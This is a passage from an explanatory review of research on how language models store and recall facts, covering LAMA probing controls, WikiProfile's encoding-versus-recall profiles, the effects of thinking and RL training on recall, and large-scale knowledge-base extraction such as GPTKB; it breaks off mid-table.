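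OptiPrompt, which Zhong and colleagues introduced, drops the requirement that a prompt consist of words at all. BERT converts each word of its input into a vector of numbers (768 of them in BERT-base), and OptiPrompt adjusts those vectors directly. A prompt for a relation is then the subject, followed by a few free vectors, followed by the blank. The method leaves the model's weights alone and chooses the vectors that make this quantity as small as possible:

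L(r) = −(1/|D(r)|) × Σ log P(blank = o | t(r, s))

D(r) is the set of training pairs of subject s and object o for relation r, which the sum runs over, and |D(r)| is the number of pairs. t(r, s) is the relation's prompt with the subject filled in, and P is the probability that BERT gives to the correct object. If BERT gives the correct object a probability of 0.5 for one fact and 0.1 for another, the negative logarithms are 0.69 and 2.30, and L is their average, 1.50. Raising either probability lowers L. The best version starts from the vectors for the words of LAMA's own template. It raised BERT-base to 48.6%, more than 50% above its original score.

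Zhong and colleagues then asked whether BERT really held that many more facts. A prompt can also lower L by making a common answer more probable for every subject, which takes no knowledge of any of them. People had assumed that learning from other facts couldn't inflate the score, since knowing that Dante was born in Florence doesn't reveal where the English poet John Donne was born.

Many of the learned prompts lead the model to give the most common answer whatever the subject. AutoPrompt's prompt for the position a person held is "[X] explorers voting municipal → consecrated ___", and BERT-base completed it with "bishop" for every person in LAMA. For six relations, AutoPrompt's prompts drew the most common training answer more than 95% of the time, even though its designers had excluded prompts containing proper nouns or the answers themselves. LPAQA's readable templates have the same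 problem to a lesser degree. LAMA's template "[X] has the position of ___" led BERT-base to answer "bishop" 9.5% of the time. With LPAQA's version, which adds "a" before the blank, the figure rose to 50.9%. Of the people in LAMA's questions about positions, 27.3% were bishops.

Cao and colleagues measured how closely the answers each prompt favours match LAMA's answers, using the KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. LAMA's templates had an average divergence of 12.27 and scored 30.4% with BERT-large. LPAQA's mined templates had a divergence of 10.40 and scored 39.5%, and AutoPrompt's had 10.27 and scored 40.4%. Three sets of prompts are too few to establish that a closer match raises the score, but some individual cases are hard to explain otherwise. For the city where a person worked, "[X] used to work in ___" scored 11.0% and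 "[X] was born in ___" scored 40.3%. The second prompt is about the wrong fact, but the cities it favours match LAMA's answers far better.

### Facts from a network that has read nothing

Zhong and colleagues tested how much could be learned from the training facts alone by fitting two simple programs to them, without a language model. One always gives the most common training answer and scores 17.3% on LAMA. The other, a Naive Bayes classifier, also uses the words in the subject's name. It starts with how common each answer is, then adjusts that answer's probability according to how often it appeared with each word in the training facts. It scores 24.6%, compared with 31.1% for BERT-base with LAMA's templates.

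The classifier does best when names hint at the answer. It gets 59.6% of the "member of" questions right. For example, it learns that organisations with "football" in their names tend to belong to FIFA and applies this to the Ghana Football Association. It scores 62.0% on manufacturers, because a product's name can include its maker's, as in "Chevrolet Impala". It scores 0.3% on capitals, where answers rarely repeat.

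These programs show that the regularities exist, but a prompt might still be unable to exploit them. Zhong and colleagues tested this by tuning prompts for a network with the same design as BERT-base but with all its weights set to random numbers. This network hasn't been trained on any text, so any "fact" it produces must come from the tuning. On a slightly reduced version of LAMA, OptiPrompt got 19.9% of the questions right with the random network and 50.8% with the real BERT-base. Nearly all its successes with the random network came from giving the most common answer, such as French for native languages (the answer to 60% of those questions). AutoPrompt got nothing right with the random network, but given its prompt for bishops, this doesn't show that it ignores the training facts.

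Tuning the random network's weights directly on the training facts let it learn rules about names. It then named the right manufacturer for 70% of products, whereas always guessing the most common manufacturer would have been right for only 9%.

The researchers used these controls to divide LAMA into easy and hard facts. A fact was easy if at least one of three models fitted only to the training facts could predict it: the Naive Bayes classifier, the random network with tuned weights, or a BERT in which only the input word vectors were random before tuning. This gave 10,546 easy facts and 23,493 hard ones. The table shows P@1 in per cent for BERT-base.

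| Prompts | LAMA | LAMA-UHN | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA's templates | 31.1 | 21.8 | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| LPAQA | 34.1 | 28.7 | 47.0 | 25.6 |
| AutoPrompt | 42.2 | 31.3 | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6 | 38.4 | 75.6 | 33.0 |

AutoPrompt improved on LAMA's templates by 27 points on the easy facts and by 2 on the hard ones, so nearly all of its gain is on facts that one can predict without BERT. OptiPrompt gained 34 points on the easy facts and 9 on the hard ones, so it seems both to exploit the training facts and to bring out some knowledge that the templates had missed. Its gain of 17.5 points on LAMA as a whole greatly overstates how much of that knowledge it brought out.

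LAMA-UHN would not have revealed this, because it deletes helpful names but keeps the uneven answers. All three methods still beat LAMA's templates on it, by 7 to 17 points. WIKI-UNI does reveal it. Xu and colleagues tested the same four kinds of prompt with BERT-base, allowing only answers of the right type, which raises every score. OptiPrompt beat LAMA's templates by 12.3 points on LAMA (49.4% against 37.1%) but by only 3.1 on WIKI-UNI (23.1% against 20.0%). AutoPrompt's lead shrank from 6.8 points to 0.6, and LPAQA went from a lead to a small deficit.

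They also scored a program that always gives the answer the model ranks highest for each prompt when the subject is hidden. On LAMA, it got 16.5% right with OptiPrompt's prompts and 13.5% with AutoPrompt's, but only 5.2% with LAMA's own templates. On WIKI-UNI it never got more than 1.7%. This weakens Cao and colleagues' claim that the original LAMA results mainly reflect a match between prompts and answers. The claim fits the learned prompts much better than the original templates, which Petroni and colleagues wrote before anyone had tuned prompts.

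On the two relations about capitals, which have no common answers to exploit, the learned prompts did worse than LAMA's templates. The templates scored 68.0%, AutoPrompt 58.0% and the best version of OptiPrompt 60.7%.

### What is left of BERT's score

Several of these tests give a corrected score for BERT with LAMA's templates. BERT-base scores 31.1% uncorrected, but 21.8% on LAMA-UHN, 22.8% when every answer counts equally, and 24.3% on the hard facts. BERT-large scores between 30% and 32% uncorrected and 16.5% on WIKI-UNI. Each corrected score still includes some lucky guesses and leaves out some facts that the model may have stored. Zhong and colleagues warn, for example, that other programs might predict some of the hard facts from the training data. But the corrections work in different ways, and a substantial score remains after each one.

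BERT scores well above the guessing baseline in most of these tests, and about ten times the baseline both on WIKI-UNI and when answers are weighted equally. The exception is LAMA-UHN, where BERT-base scores two points below the baseline. This doesn't show that BERT-base ignores the subject, because a model can use the subject on every question and still score below a baseline that is given the most common answers.

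Another sign of stored facts is that a model's LAMA score depends on its training text. In the 2022 paper, Cao and colleagues trained GPT-2 and BERT further on 99,000 sentences, varying how many came from the Wikipedia passages behind LAMA and how many from ordinary web pages. A medium-sized GPT-2 scored 22.1% on LAMA with web pages only and 33.1% with Wikipedia passages only. BERT-large scored 33.1% and 42.5%. GPT-2's original training text did not include Wikipedia, and the gap between the two models narrowed from 16 points to 9 when both trained on the passages. The passages could also have taught the models which answers are common in Wikipedia, so new facts may not account for the whole gain.

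Saynova and colleagues sorted a model's completions into exact recall, recall helped by cues such as names, guesswork and ordinary language modelling, then examined which parts of the network mattered for each. The middle layers were important for exact recall, while late layers at the last word of the prompt were critical for guesses and cue-based answers.

Cao and colleagues ran their WIKI-UNI tests only on masked models, and models have since grown much larger. *Predictable Confabulations* (May 2026) tests 38 models on scholarly references. Recall rises along an S-shaped curve with the number of a model's parameters and the frequency of the topic in its training text. At the bottom of the curve, models fabricate answers from a template, and at the top, recall is close to its maximum. Larger models extend their recall to rarer topics rather than improving equally on all topics. This suggests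 that larger models still guess, but about more obscure things.

Researchers have also built controls for guessing into newer tests. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports that 16 open models correct a large share of their wrong answers when given the first token of the right one. Because any hint could narrow down a guess, the study also compared correct beginnings with wrong ones of the same answer type to which the model had assigned equal probability, in cases where the correct beginning was not among the model's top candidates. The models continued the correct beginnings more confidently, which guessing from type and frequency alone would not explain.

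The evidence on names in newer models is less clear. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares invented names with common real ones in five languages, using questions that reach a fact through an intervening context. Recall was worse with the context, but real names and their origins had mixed effects, with no consistent pattern. This is some evidence against a strong reliance on names, but it does not repeat Poerner and colleagues' test, which concerned the names of the people the questions were about.

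### When a guess is good enough

All of these controls treat a correct guess as a fault, but correct guesses are useful to someone who wants predictions. LAMA-UHN leaves out "Fiat Multipla is produced by ___" because a correct answer is not evidence that the model memorized the fact. The rule that a car with "Fiat" in its name comes from Fiat will also work for cars that Fiat has not designed yet, about which the model can have no stored facts.

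Elazar and colleagues make a similar distinction with the physicist Enrico Fermi, who was born in Rome. If the training text gives his birthplace, a model that answers "Rome" because his name is Italian has failed to recall the fact. If the text doesn't give it, a good model should make an educated guess from his name. The researchers count such guesses as a fault in their own experiments only because the facts they test come from Wikipedia, which was in the models' training data.

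A regularity helps with prediction only if it also holds among the cases one wants to predict. "Antarctica" dominates the answers to LAMA's continent questions because of an accident of sampling. OptiPrompt learned this pattern well enough to score 86% on those questions with BERT-base, but it also put Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, in Antarctica. The same problem appeared on WIKI-UNI, where the answer frequencies were completely different from LAMA's. BERT's predictions hardly changed, which means it used nearly the same prior for two very different populations, and its precision fell by almost half.

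That prior also depends on the wording. Adding "a" to a prompt made BERT-base five times as likely to call someone a bishop, though the word carried no information about the people in question. The model went from predicting far too few bishops to far too many. A prior taken from a single prompt is therefore likely to depend partly on the phrasing.

Zhong and colleagues add that optimising any statistical model to predict facts is likely to teach it stereotypes, because it learns to link names with answers. A rule that is right for most people with Italian names can improve average accuracy while always being wrong about the rest. This matters more when the prediction affects a particular person than when the goal is to estimate an average.

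The random-network control helps in choosing a tool for prediction, though its designers did not emphasise this use. When Zhong and colleagues tuned all the weights of BERT-base on the training facts, it scored 51.9%. A network of the same design that started from random weights and was tuned on the same facts scored 19.8%. The difference of 32 points is what BERT gained from pretraining, whether as stored facts or as regularities. The same question of how much came from pretraining arises when researchers train linear probes to read economic statistics from hidden states, since a probe can also learn from its training examples.

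This 32-point gain cannot be assumed to hold for new cases, though, because BERT's training text included Wikipedia, which contains most of LAMA's facts. Some of the gain must come from memorized test answers. Measuring how much the regularities alone contribute would require testing the model on facts it could not have read.

Zhong and colleagues suggest that factual probes could help people choose between models if probing scores correlated with performance on downstream tasks. They did not test for this correlation.

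## What frontier models store and what they can recall

In most studies of BERT, researchers asked how many of its correct answers were guesses. The strongest current models answer far more questions correctly, and researchers now also study why they get others wrong. A model may miss a fact because its weights do not contain it, or because they contain it but the question does not elicit it.

### Scores that count only right answers

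Most published scores cannot separate these two causes. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google test with this limitation, FACTS Parametric. Its 2,104 questions cover things that many people look up, such as a boxer's record or who played the harmonica on a television theme. Every answer is in Wikipedia, so it was very probably in the models' training data. To make the test hard, the researchers kept only questions that five open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) all got wrong. Without web search, Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.4% correctly, GPT-5 about 56% and Claude 4.5 Opus about 31%. In March 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 78.9%, according to The Aggregate Digest's newsletter, *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026).

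SimpleQA Verified has 1,000 short questions, originally chosen because they were difficult for GPT-4. When Google released the test in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, with 55.6 out of 100. The score combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Both tests exclude easy questions, so a score of 76% doesn't mean that a model has stored 76% of Wikipedia.

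The scores also depend on how often a model declines to answer. On FACTS Parametric, OpenAI's o3 got slightly more questions right than GPT-5 (57.0% against 55.7%), but it declined only 1.9% of them, while GPT-5 declined 13.3%. Of the questions each model attempted, GPT-5 got 64.3% right and o3 58.2%. Rates of declining can differ much more than this. In the research institute Epoch AI's own runs of SimpleQA Verified, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%, according to its *SimpleQA Verified* page. In August 2026 Epoch AI began adding an instruction to treat the test as a guessing game with no penalty for mistakes, and the average share of questions declined fell from 15% to under 1%. This makes models easier to compare, but it also leads to more of the lucky guesses that the critics of LAMA tried to remove.

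Scores for the newest models also reflect both knowledge and caution. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declines closed-book questions less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right and more wrong answers, which leaves its net score slightly lower. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* test scores models from −100 to 100, with 0 for a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones. The best model scored 4.8 in the benchmark's early results, and by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led with 44. This rise could come from storing more facts, recalling them better, or declining questions the model would otherwise get wrong.

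### Ten questions about each fact

When a model fails to answer a factual question, the remedy depends on whether its weights contain the fact. Calderon and colleagues illustrate this with a model that can't name the famous band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis). A larger model or more training text should help if the weights don't contain the answer. If they do, the model may instead need further training in answering questions, or more computation before each answer.

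To tell the two causes apart, the researchers built WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts with ten questions about each. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out names, dates, numbers and other details from the opening paragraphs of 10,000 Wikipedia articles, choosing ones that a reader could not guess from the preceding text. It then wrote the questions and used Google Search to drop any with more than one possible answer. The researchers checked by hand the 237 facts on which four frontier models all failed some question, and removed 43.

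One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. Two of the questions come with the Wikipedia paragraph, cut off just before Paterson's name. The model has to continue the paragraph in one and answer a question about the missing name in the other. Four more questions come without the paragraph. Two of these ask for the bassist, one in Wikipedia's words and one in everyday language. The other two reverse the question and ask for the band that Paterson formed. The last four questions repeat these four as multiple choice.

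Each of 13 models answered every question eight times, with thinking and again without. Thinking here means the text that a model writes before its final answer, such as possible answers and related facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers, and a grader based on GPT-5 agreed with it on 98.2% of a sample. The grade for a question q is

g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + wrong answers)

which leaves out answers that the grader could not classify as right or wrong. A model passes a question if g(q) is above 0.5. It needs one pass on the two questions with the paragraph to encode a fact, and a pass on all four without it to know the fact. Only the answers given without thinking count for encoding, because a model that thinks might work the fact out from other facts.

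For example, a model might continue the paragraph correctly two times out of eight but answer the question after it correctly six times. It then encodes the fact. If it also gets both direct questions right every time but names the band only three times in eight when asked in reverse, it does not know the fact. The researchers sort every fact into one of five profiles:

- Encoding failure: the model neither encodes the fact nor knows it.
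- Recall failure: it encodes the fact but doesn't know it, even with thinking.
- Recall with thinking: it encodes the fact but knows it only with thinking.
- Direct recall: it encodes the fact and knows it without thinking.
- Inference without encoding: it doesn't encode the fact but gets the questions right with thinking, perhaps by deduction or an educated guess.

For four of the models, the table shows the percentage of facts in each profile. Gemma 3 is a family of open-weight models from Google, and 27B and 1B stand for 27 billion and one billion parameters.

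| Profile | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Recall failure | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Recall with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Direct recall | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Inference without encoding | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encode 98% and 95% of the facts, respectively. They fail to recall 26% and 34% directly, and still fail to recall 11% and 12% with thinking. By this measure, most of their remaining errors concern facts they have encoded.

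These figures cover 13 models that Google and OpenAI released by the end of 2025. The set includes no Claude model and nothing as recent as GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4. The paper appeared in February 2026, and Calderon and colleagues reported the same models when they summarised it in August. Newer models probably do better, but a later version does not always beat an earlier one. GPT-5.2 encoded 92% of the facts, compared with 95% for GPT-5. GPT-4.1, which has no special training in thinking, directly recalled 66%, compared with 62% for GPT-5.

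The 95–98% figure also applies only to these facts. The researchers chose facts that models were likely to have stored, so that they could test small models as well. Facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles are among the best documented in the training text, so the figure can't be used to estimate how much a model has stored about, say, wages in a particular town.

### What larger models gain

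The effect of size is clearest in the Gemma 3 models because they belong to one family. Encoding failures fell from 85% of the facts in the 1B model to 23% in the 27B model, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that scaling increases what a model stores but does not necessarily improve its access to what it stores.

The second half of this conclusion depends on the denominator, because a model that stores more facts has more that it can fail to recall. Larger Gemma models store more facts and also directly recall a larger share of what they store, from about 6% in the 1B model to 24% in the 4B, 37% in the 12B and 47% in the 27B. Even the 27B model fails to directly recall about half of the facts it stores, compared with about a quarter for Gemini 3 Pro.

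### How far to trust the encoding test

Part of the gap between encoding and knowing comes from the definitions, because encoding a fact requires passing only one test out of two, while knowing it requires passing all four. If test results were independent, a model with a 90% chance of passing each test, with or without the paragraph, would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts and know 0.9⁴ = 66% of them. This is close to the results for the frontier models, even though the paragraph makes no difference to this hypothetical model. Real results on the same fact are not independent, so the calculation exaggerates the effect.

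The researchers defend the different definitions by arguing that one correct reproduction is enough to show that a fact is in the weights, and that knowledge should not depend on how someone asks. They also repeated the analysis with other thresholds, up to 0.99, and found that encoding was still nearly complete in frontier models. This is a reasonable defence of each definition, but the two percentages remain hard to compare. Comparisons that use the same questions on both sides, such as results with and without thinking, avoid this problem.

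The paragraph, which has a median length of 100 words, may also narrow down the answer so far that a model can guess it. For example, if it includes a film's Italian origin and release year, only a few festivals are plausible places for the premiere. Calderon and colleagues tried to screen out such cases. They instructed Gemini to reject the blank in "Airlink is based in Johannesburg, ___", because anyone can fill in the country without having heard of the airline, and to reject "Chinese cuisine" as the completion of a sentence about bang bang chicken that has just given the dish's Chinese name.

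But this screen relies on a language model's judgement of what is guessable. A more direct check, similar to Saynova and colleagues' test of GPT-2 XL with invented people, would be to replace the names in each paragraph with made-up ones and see how often models still fill the blank with the original answer. The paragraph seems to matter a great deal for Gemma 3 1B, which reproduced 14% of the facts with it but recalled only 2% without it, even with thinking. The paragraph may have helped the model recall stored facts or guess the answers, and the encoding test can't distinguish between the two.

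Doubt about the encoding test affects few facts for the strongest models. For 87% of the facts, Gemini 3 Pro answers all four questions correctly once it can think. Guessing probably doesn't explain most of these answers, since the questions come without the paragraph and ask in both directions. Only the 11% of facts in the recall-failure profile depend entirely on the encoding test. Even if Gemini 3 Pro had guessed on all of those, it would still have stored about 87% of the facts. The same calculation gives a range of 83% to 95% for GPT-5 and a much wider range of 45% to 76% for Gemma 3 27B.

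Gemini 3 Pro misses about 27% of the facts without thinking, but recovers more than half of them with thinking. The study's safest claim is that the model had stored these recovered facts and failed to produce them when asked directly. The 12–13% that it misses even with thinking could include many facts that it never stored.

### Rare facts

Language models do worse on facts that few texts mention, as Kandpal and colleagues and Mallen and colleagues documented in 2023. Researchers usually took this as a limit on how much a model can store. Calderon and colleagues compared the fifth of their facts from the least-viewed Wikipedia pages with the fifth from the most-viewed. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. The gap was wider in recall, with the model directly recalling 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones.

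A test that counted only correct answers would combine the encoding and recall rates. Gemini 3 Pro would get about 60% of the rare facts right (0.945 × 0.633) and 84% of the popular ones. If it encoded rare facts as well as popular ones but recalled them no better than it does now, its score on rare facts would rise only to 63%. The difference in encoding therefore accounts for about 3 of the 24 points between the two scores.

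Rarity still affects storage. Gemini 3 Pro fails to encode 5.5% of the rare facts and 0.5% of the popular ones. In the three smallest Gemma models, the recall gap was not much larger than the encoding gap, so the older interpretation may have been right for the weaker models of its time. Page views are also only a rough measure of how often a fact occurs in the training text, and every fact tested was prominent enough to appear in the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article. The results therefore don't rule out that models fail to store more obscure facts, such as a local statistic that appears in one government table.

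### Asking in reverse

Models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often could not produce A when asked about B, a failure that Berglund and colleagues named the "reversal curse" in 2023. On WikiProfile, 12 of the 13 models showed the same weakness. GPT-5 answered the direct questions correctly for 82.9% of the facts it encoded and the reverse questions for 74%. It knew roughly 65% of these facts in both directions, so about half of its failures on encoded facts were on the reverse question alone.

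When the models could instead choose from four answers, the reverse questions were easier than the direct ones for nine models and about as hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have stored the link in both directions and only fail to recall it in one.

This inference is weaker than it looks because a model offered "Love and Money" as an option can start from the band's name and check whether its bassist was Paterson, which is the direction in which Wikipedia states the fact. A model that had stored the link only in that direction could therefore do well on the multiple-choice version without being able to get from Paterson to the band. The result still shows that the information is somewhere in the weights and that a prompt containing the right name can bring it out.

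The direction in which a model can recall a fact matters for prediction because a downstream task rarely starts from the same piece of information as the text the model learned from. For example, an encyclopedia article on a town may give its main industry, but someone choosing places to survey may need a list of towns that depend on a given industry. A model could have stored every such article and still leave most of those towns out.

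### Asking in other words

BERT's scores varied widely with the wording of the prompt. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues also found that BERT and similar models often give inconsistent answers to paraphrases of the same question. WikiProfile asks each question in two ways because a model that knows a fact should answer correctly however the question is worded.

Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical tests on 13 models, comparing Wikipedia-like with everyday phrasing, with and without thinking, in both directions and in both question formats. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no significant difference between the two phrasings. BERT was much more sensitive to wording. Part of the reason for the change may be that developers now train models to answer questions from users, who phrase them in many different ways.

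However, these tests compared overall success rates, so a fact that a model got right only in the first wording would cancel out one it got right only in the second. The finding shows that neither style of question is harder on average, but not that a model answers consistently when a question about the same fact is reworded. The study also compares two clear phrasings that a program had checked for ambiguity, whereas the prompts people write for prediction tasks vary much more.

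### What thinking adds

Thinking before answering helped models recall facts even when the question required no chain of reasoning, such as where Oasis played their first show. In models trained to think before answering, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that they encoded but could not recall directly. It helped most where direct recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20 points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones, which cut the gap between them from 21 points to 12.5. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the gap from 9 points to 2.

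Calderon and colleagues considered whether thinking merely makes answers more varied, so that one of the eight is more likely to be right by chance. That should make a model less consistent, but most of the models trained to think became more consistent, answering more questions correctly on nearly every attempt. The Gemma models, which were only instructed to reason step by step, did become less consistent. An instruction alone may not be enough to make a model more consistent, although the Gemma models also differ from the others in size and training data.

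Another possibility is that the models deduce the answer from related facts. If so, thinking should also help with facts that a model does not encode, but it recovered at most about 20% of those. This favours recall, but the researchers acknowledge that facts a model does not encode are probably obscure, and that the model may hold few related facts from which to deduce them.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, examined why thinking helps. They compared the same models with thinking on and off, so the weights did not change, and drew 100 answers to each question. With thinking on, the chance that at least one answer was correct remained higher even after 100 attempts, and for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified it nearly doubled in some cases. Questions labelled as needing several steps benefited no more than simple ones.

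In one experiment, researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the words "Let me think", repeated to the same length. This filler raised accuracy on a single attempt from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, a set of questions built from templates. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the gain did not come only from switching thinking on. The researchers propose that each extra token gives the model another round of internal computation before it answers. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit grew with the length of the filler up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

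The content of the thinking also matters. The researchers extracted the facts the model had mentioned while thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest as a list. Even with thinking off, the model did considerably better with this list than with filler of similar length. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name when asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking off. With thinking on, it had listed the kings in order, and when the researchers supplied that list without the tenth king, it answered correctly. Related facts may also be why a Wikipedia paragraph helps a model recall a fact in WikiProfile, although in both cases they may help the model guess as well as remember.

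Recalling related facts while thinking can also lead a model to a wrong answer if it gets those facts wrong. Gekhman and colleagues used a version of Gemini with web search to check every fact in the thinking. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of final answers were correct when all the intermediate facts were, compared with 32.2% when at least one was wrong. Most of that difference is probably due to hard questions, which cause errors in both the thinking and the answer. The effect was much smaller, but still present, when comparing attempts at the same question. Choosing only attempts with correct intermediate facts would have raised accuracy from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions and from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA Verified.

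Calderon and colleagues found that frontier models could recall 10–20% of the facts they tested only by thinking. Turning thinking on or off can therefore change which stored facts contribute to a model's predictions. Thinking also adds time and expense, and it remains unclear when a model should use it.

### Training models to recall

If models store facts that they cannot produce, training might teach them to produce more. Ma and Hewitt, in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), found that four reasoning models answered factual questions better when told to think step by step, an instruction they did not need for mathematics or programming. Ma and Hewitt then found that reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely, can teach models to retrieve stored facts better.

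Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning to train models to give short answers without thinking first, rewarding an answer only if another model judged it correct. They removed every test question about a fact that also occurred in training, so that the models could not score well by memorising the training answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after training for two of their three main models.

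| Test | Llama 3.1 8B before | Llama 3.1 8B after | Qwen2.5 7B before | Qwen2.5 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.5 | 69.9 | 49.4 | 59.9 |
| Natural Questions | 30.2 | 46.4 | 21.4 | 34.1 |
| PopQA | 23.5 | 31.4 | 17.0 | 22.3 |
| SimpleQA | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 3.9 |

Large models improved too, with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 going from 34.6% to 49.6% on Natural Questions. To find the source of the gain, the researchers drew many answers from each model before this training. A trained model's first or second answer was often as good as the best of 16 or 32 answers from the same model before training, but with 256 attempts the earlier model could usually reach the same facts. Training had mostly raised the probability of correct answers that the model could already give but rarely did. This fits the idea of lost keys, in which models store facts they fail to recall. It also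 resembles Petroni and colleagues' finding that BERT ranked the right object in its top ten far more often than first.

The method works only if the model sometimes produces a correct answer to reward. Questions that a model never got right in 128 attempts before training made up 18% of the training data but, used alone, produced 83% of the gain, because the model still occasionally answered them correctly during training. The method produced no useful gain on SimpleQA, where the models began at 4–5%. SimpleQA asks about obscure details, and models of this size have probably not stored most of them.

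Another possible explanation is that training taught the models which answers are common, as happened with the learned prompts for BERT, since removing shared facts still leaves shared regularities. Yang and colleagues' results are mixed evidence for this. Training on one set of questions also helped on the others, apart from SimpleQA, even though the sets differ in subject and style. Ordinary training on correct answers should also pick up regularities, yet it made Llama slightly worse on Natural Questions. But on PopQA, which uses question templates like LAMA's, it raised Llama to 29.5% and Qwen to 22.1%, nearly as high as reinforcement learning did. Some of the gain on PopQA may therefore come from better guessing, since a lucky guess earns the same reward as a stored fact.

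## Having models write out everything they know

LAMA and WikiProfile test only the facts their makers chose to include, a limitation researchers call availability bias. The alternative is to prompt a model to list every fact it can about one subject, then to do the same for everything named in its answer, and so on, and to check the results afterwards.

### From one name to a hundred million triples

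Researchers came to this method in stages. A 2022 competition on building knowledge bases from language models still fixed the subjects and 12 relations in advance. In *Prompting as Probing*, Alivanistos, Báez Santamaría and colleagues (2022) describe their winning entry in one track. They let GPT-3 give several answers or none, and for some relations they then asked it whether each answer was true. In *Evaluating the Knowledge Base Completion Potential of GPT*, Veseli, Razniewski and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3 to fill gaps in Wikidata. They estimated that its most confident answers could add 27 million facts at 90% precision. About 26 million of these concern the language of a work or a person, and the researchers suspect the model often guessed a person's native language from the name.

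*Crawling The Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models* (Cohen, Geva and colleagues, 2023) extracted facts from GPT-3 without a fixed list of relations. The researchers gave the model a name, such as Alan Turing, had it list the relations that apply, and asked for the object of each. They then repeated the process with the names in the answers. To discourage guessing, they showed the model sample questions with the answer "Don't know", and they kept an object only if at least two wordings of the relation produced it. Between 82% and 92% of the facts they kept were correct. They could not measure what share of GPT-3's knowledge they had extracted, because nobody has a complete list to compare with.

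GPTKB applies the idea on a much larger scale. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, built it from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They began with Vannevar Bush, the American engineer who proposed linked documents in 1945, and a program then repeated three steps:

1. It asks the model for all the facts it knows about the subject, as triples. For Bush, these include his affiliation with MIT and his birth in Everett, Massachusetts.
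2. It has the same model pick out the objects that are named things, such as MIT, and set aside the rest, such as dates and job titles.
3. It adds each new name to the end of a queue and returns to step 1 with the next name in line.

The program reached MIT after one round, Alan Turing after two and Kyoto after three. Hu and colleagues stopped it after ten rounds. By then it had queried the model on 5.8 million names and received facts about 2.9 million of them. Collecting the 101 million triples took 27 hours and cost $3,500.

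The size of the resulting knowledge base is a poor measure of how much the model knows, because it depends partly on the prompt and because a model that makes things up can produce a much larger one than a more reliable model. The prompt suggested 50 to 100 facts for very popular subjects and 5 or 10 for less popular ones, and 860,000 subjects ended up with ten triples. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2025) restricted the procedure to ancient Babylon to see whether it would run out of names. With GPT-4.1-mini, all ten runs ended, after about 1,700 names on average. Llama 4 Scout had produced 440,000 names after four days and was still going, with most of its triples invented.

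### Checking what the models wrote

To check a triple, Hu and colleagues searched the web for its subject and object, then had another model, Llama 3.1 70B, judge whether the top five snippets supported it. A year later, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *GPTKB v1.5*, repeated the extraction with GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, for about $14,000. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, built GPTKB 2.0 from GPT-5.1 with a new method for handling names.

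*LLMpedia* has models write encyclopedia articles instead of triples. GPT-5-mini wrote about a million, and a DeepSeek model and Llama 3.3 wrote about 120,000 each. For each subject, the model drafts section headings, writes the article from memory and marks the names in it that might deserve their own articles. GPT-5-mini marked 70 million names. Removing repeats, near-duplicates and generic terms such as "engineer" left about 1.06 million new subjects.

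The researchers audited a sample of the articles. GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, split each article into up to ten claims and labelled each one supported, refuted or lacking sufficient evidence. The evidence was the subject's Wikipedia article or, in a separate check, pages from 133 vetted websites. A program retrieved it using only the subject's name, so that the article being checked could not influence the choice of evidence. A human reviewer checked a sample of the verdicts and agreed with about nine in ten of those marked "supported" or "insufficient", but rejected at least 9 of 33 refutations.

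The table gives the results of the automated checks in per cent. Each GPTKB column is based on 1,000 sampled triples. The *LLMpedia* column covers GPT-5-mini's articles on the 567 of 1,000 sampled subjects that have a Wikipedia article.

| | GPTKB | GPTKB v1.5 | GPTKB 2.0 | *LLMpedia* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5-mini |
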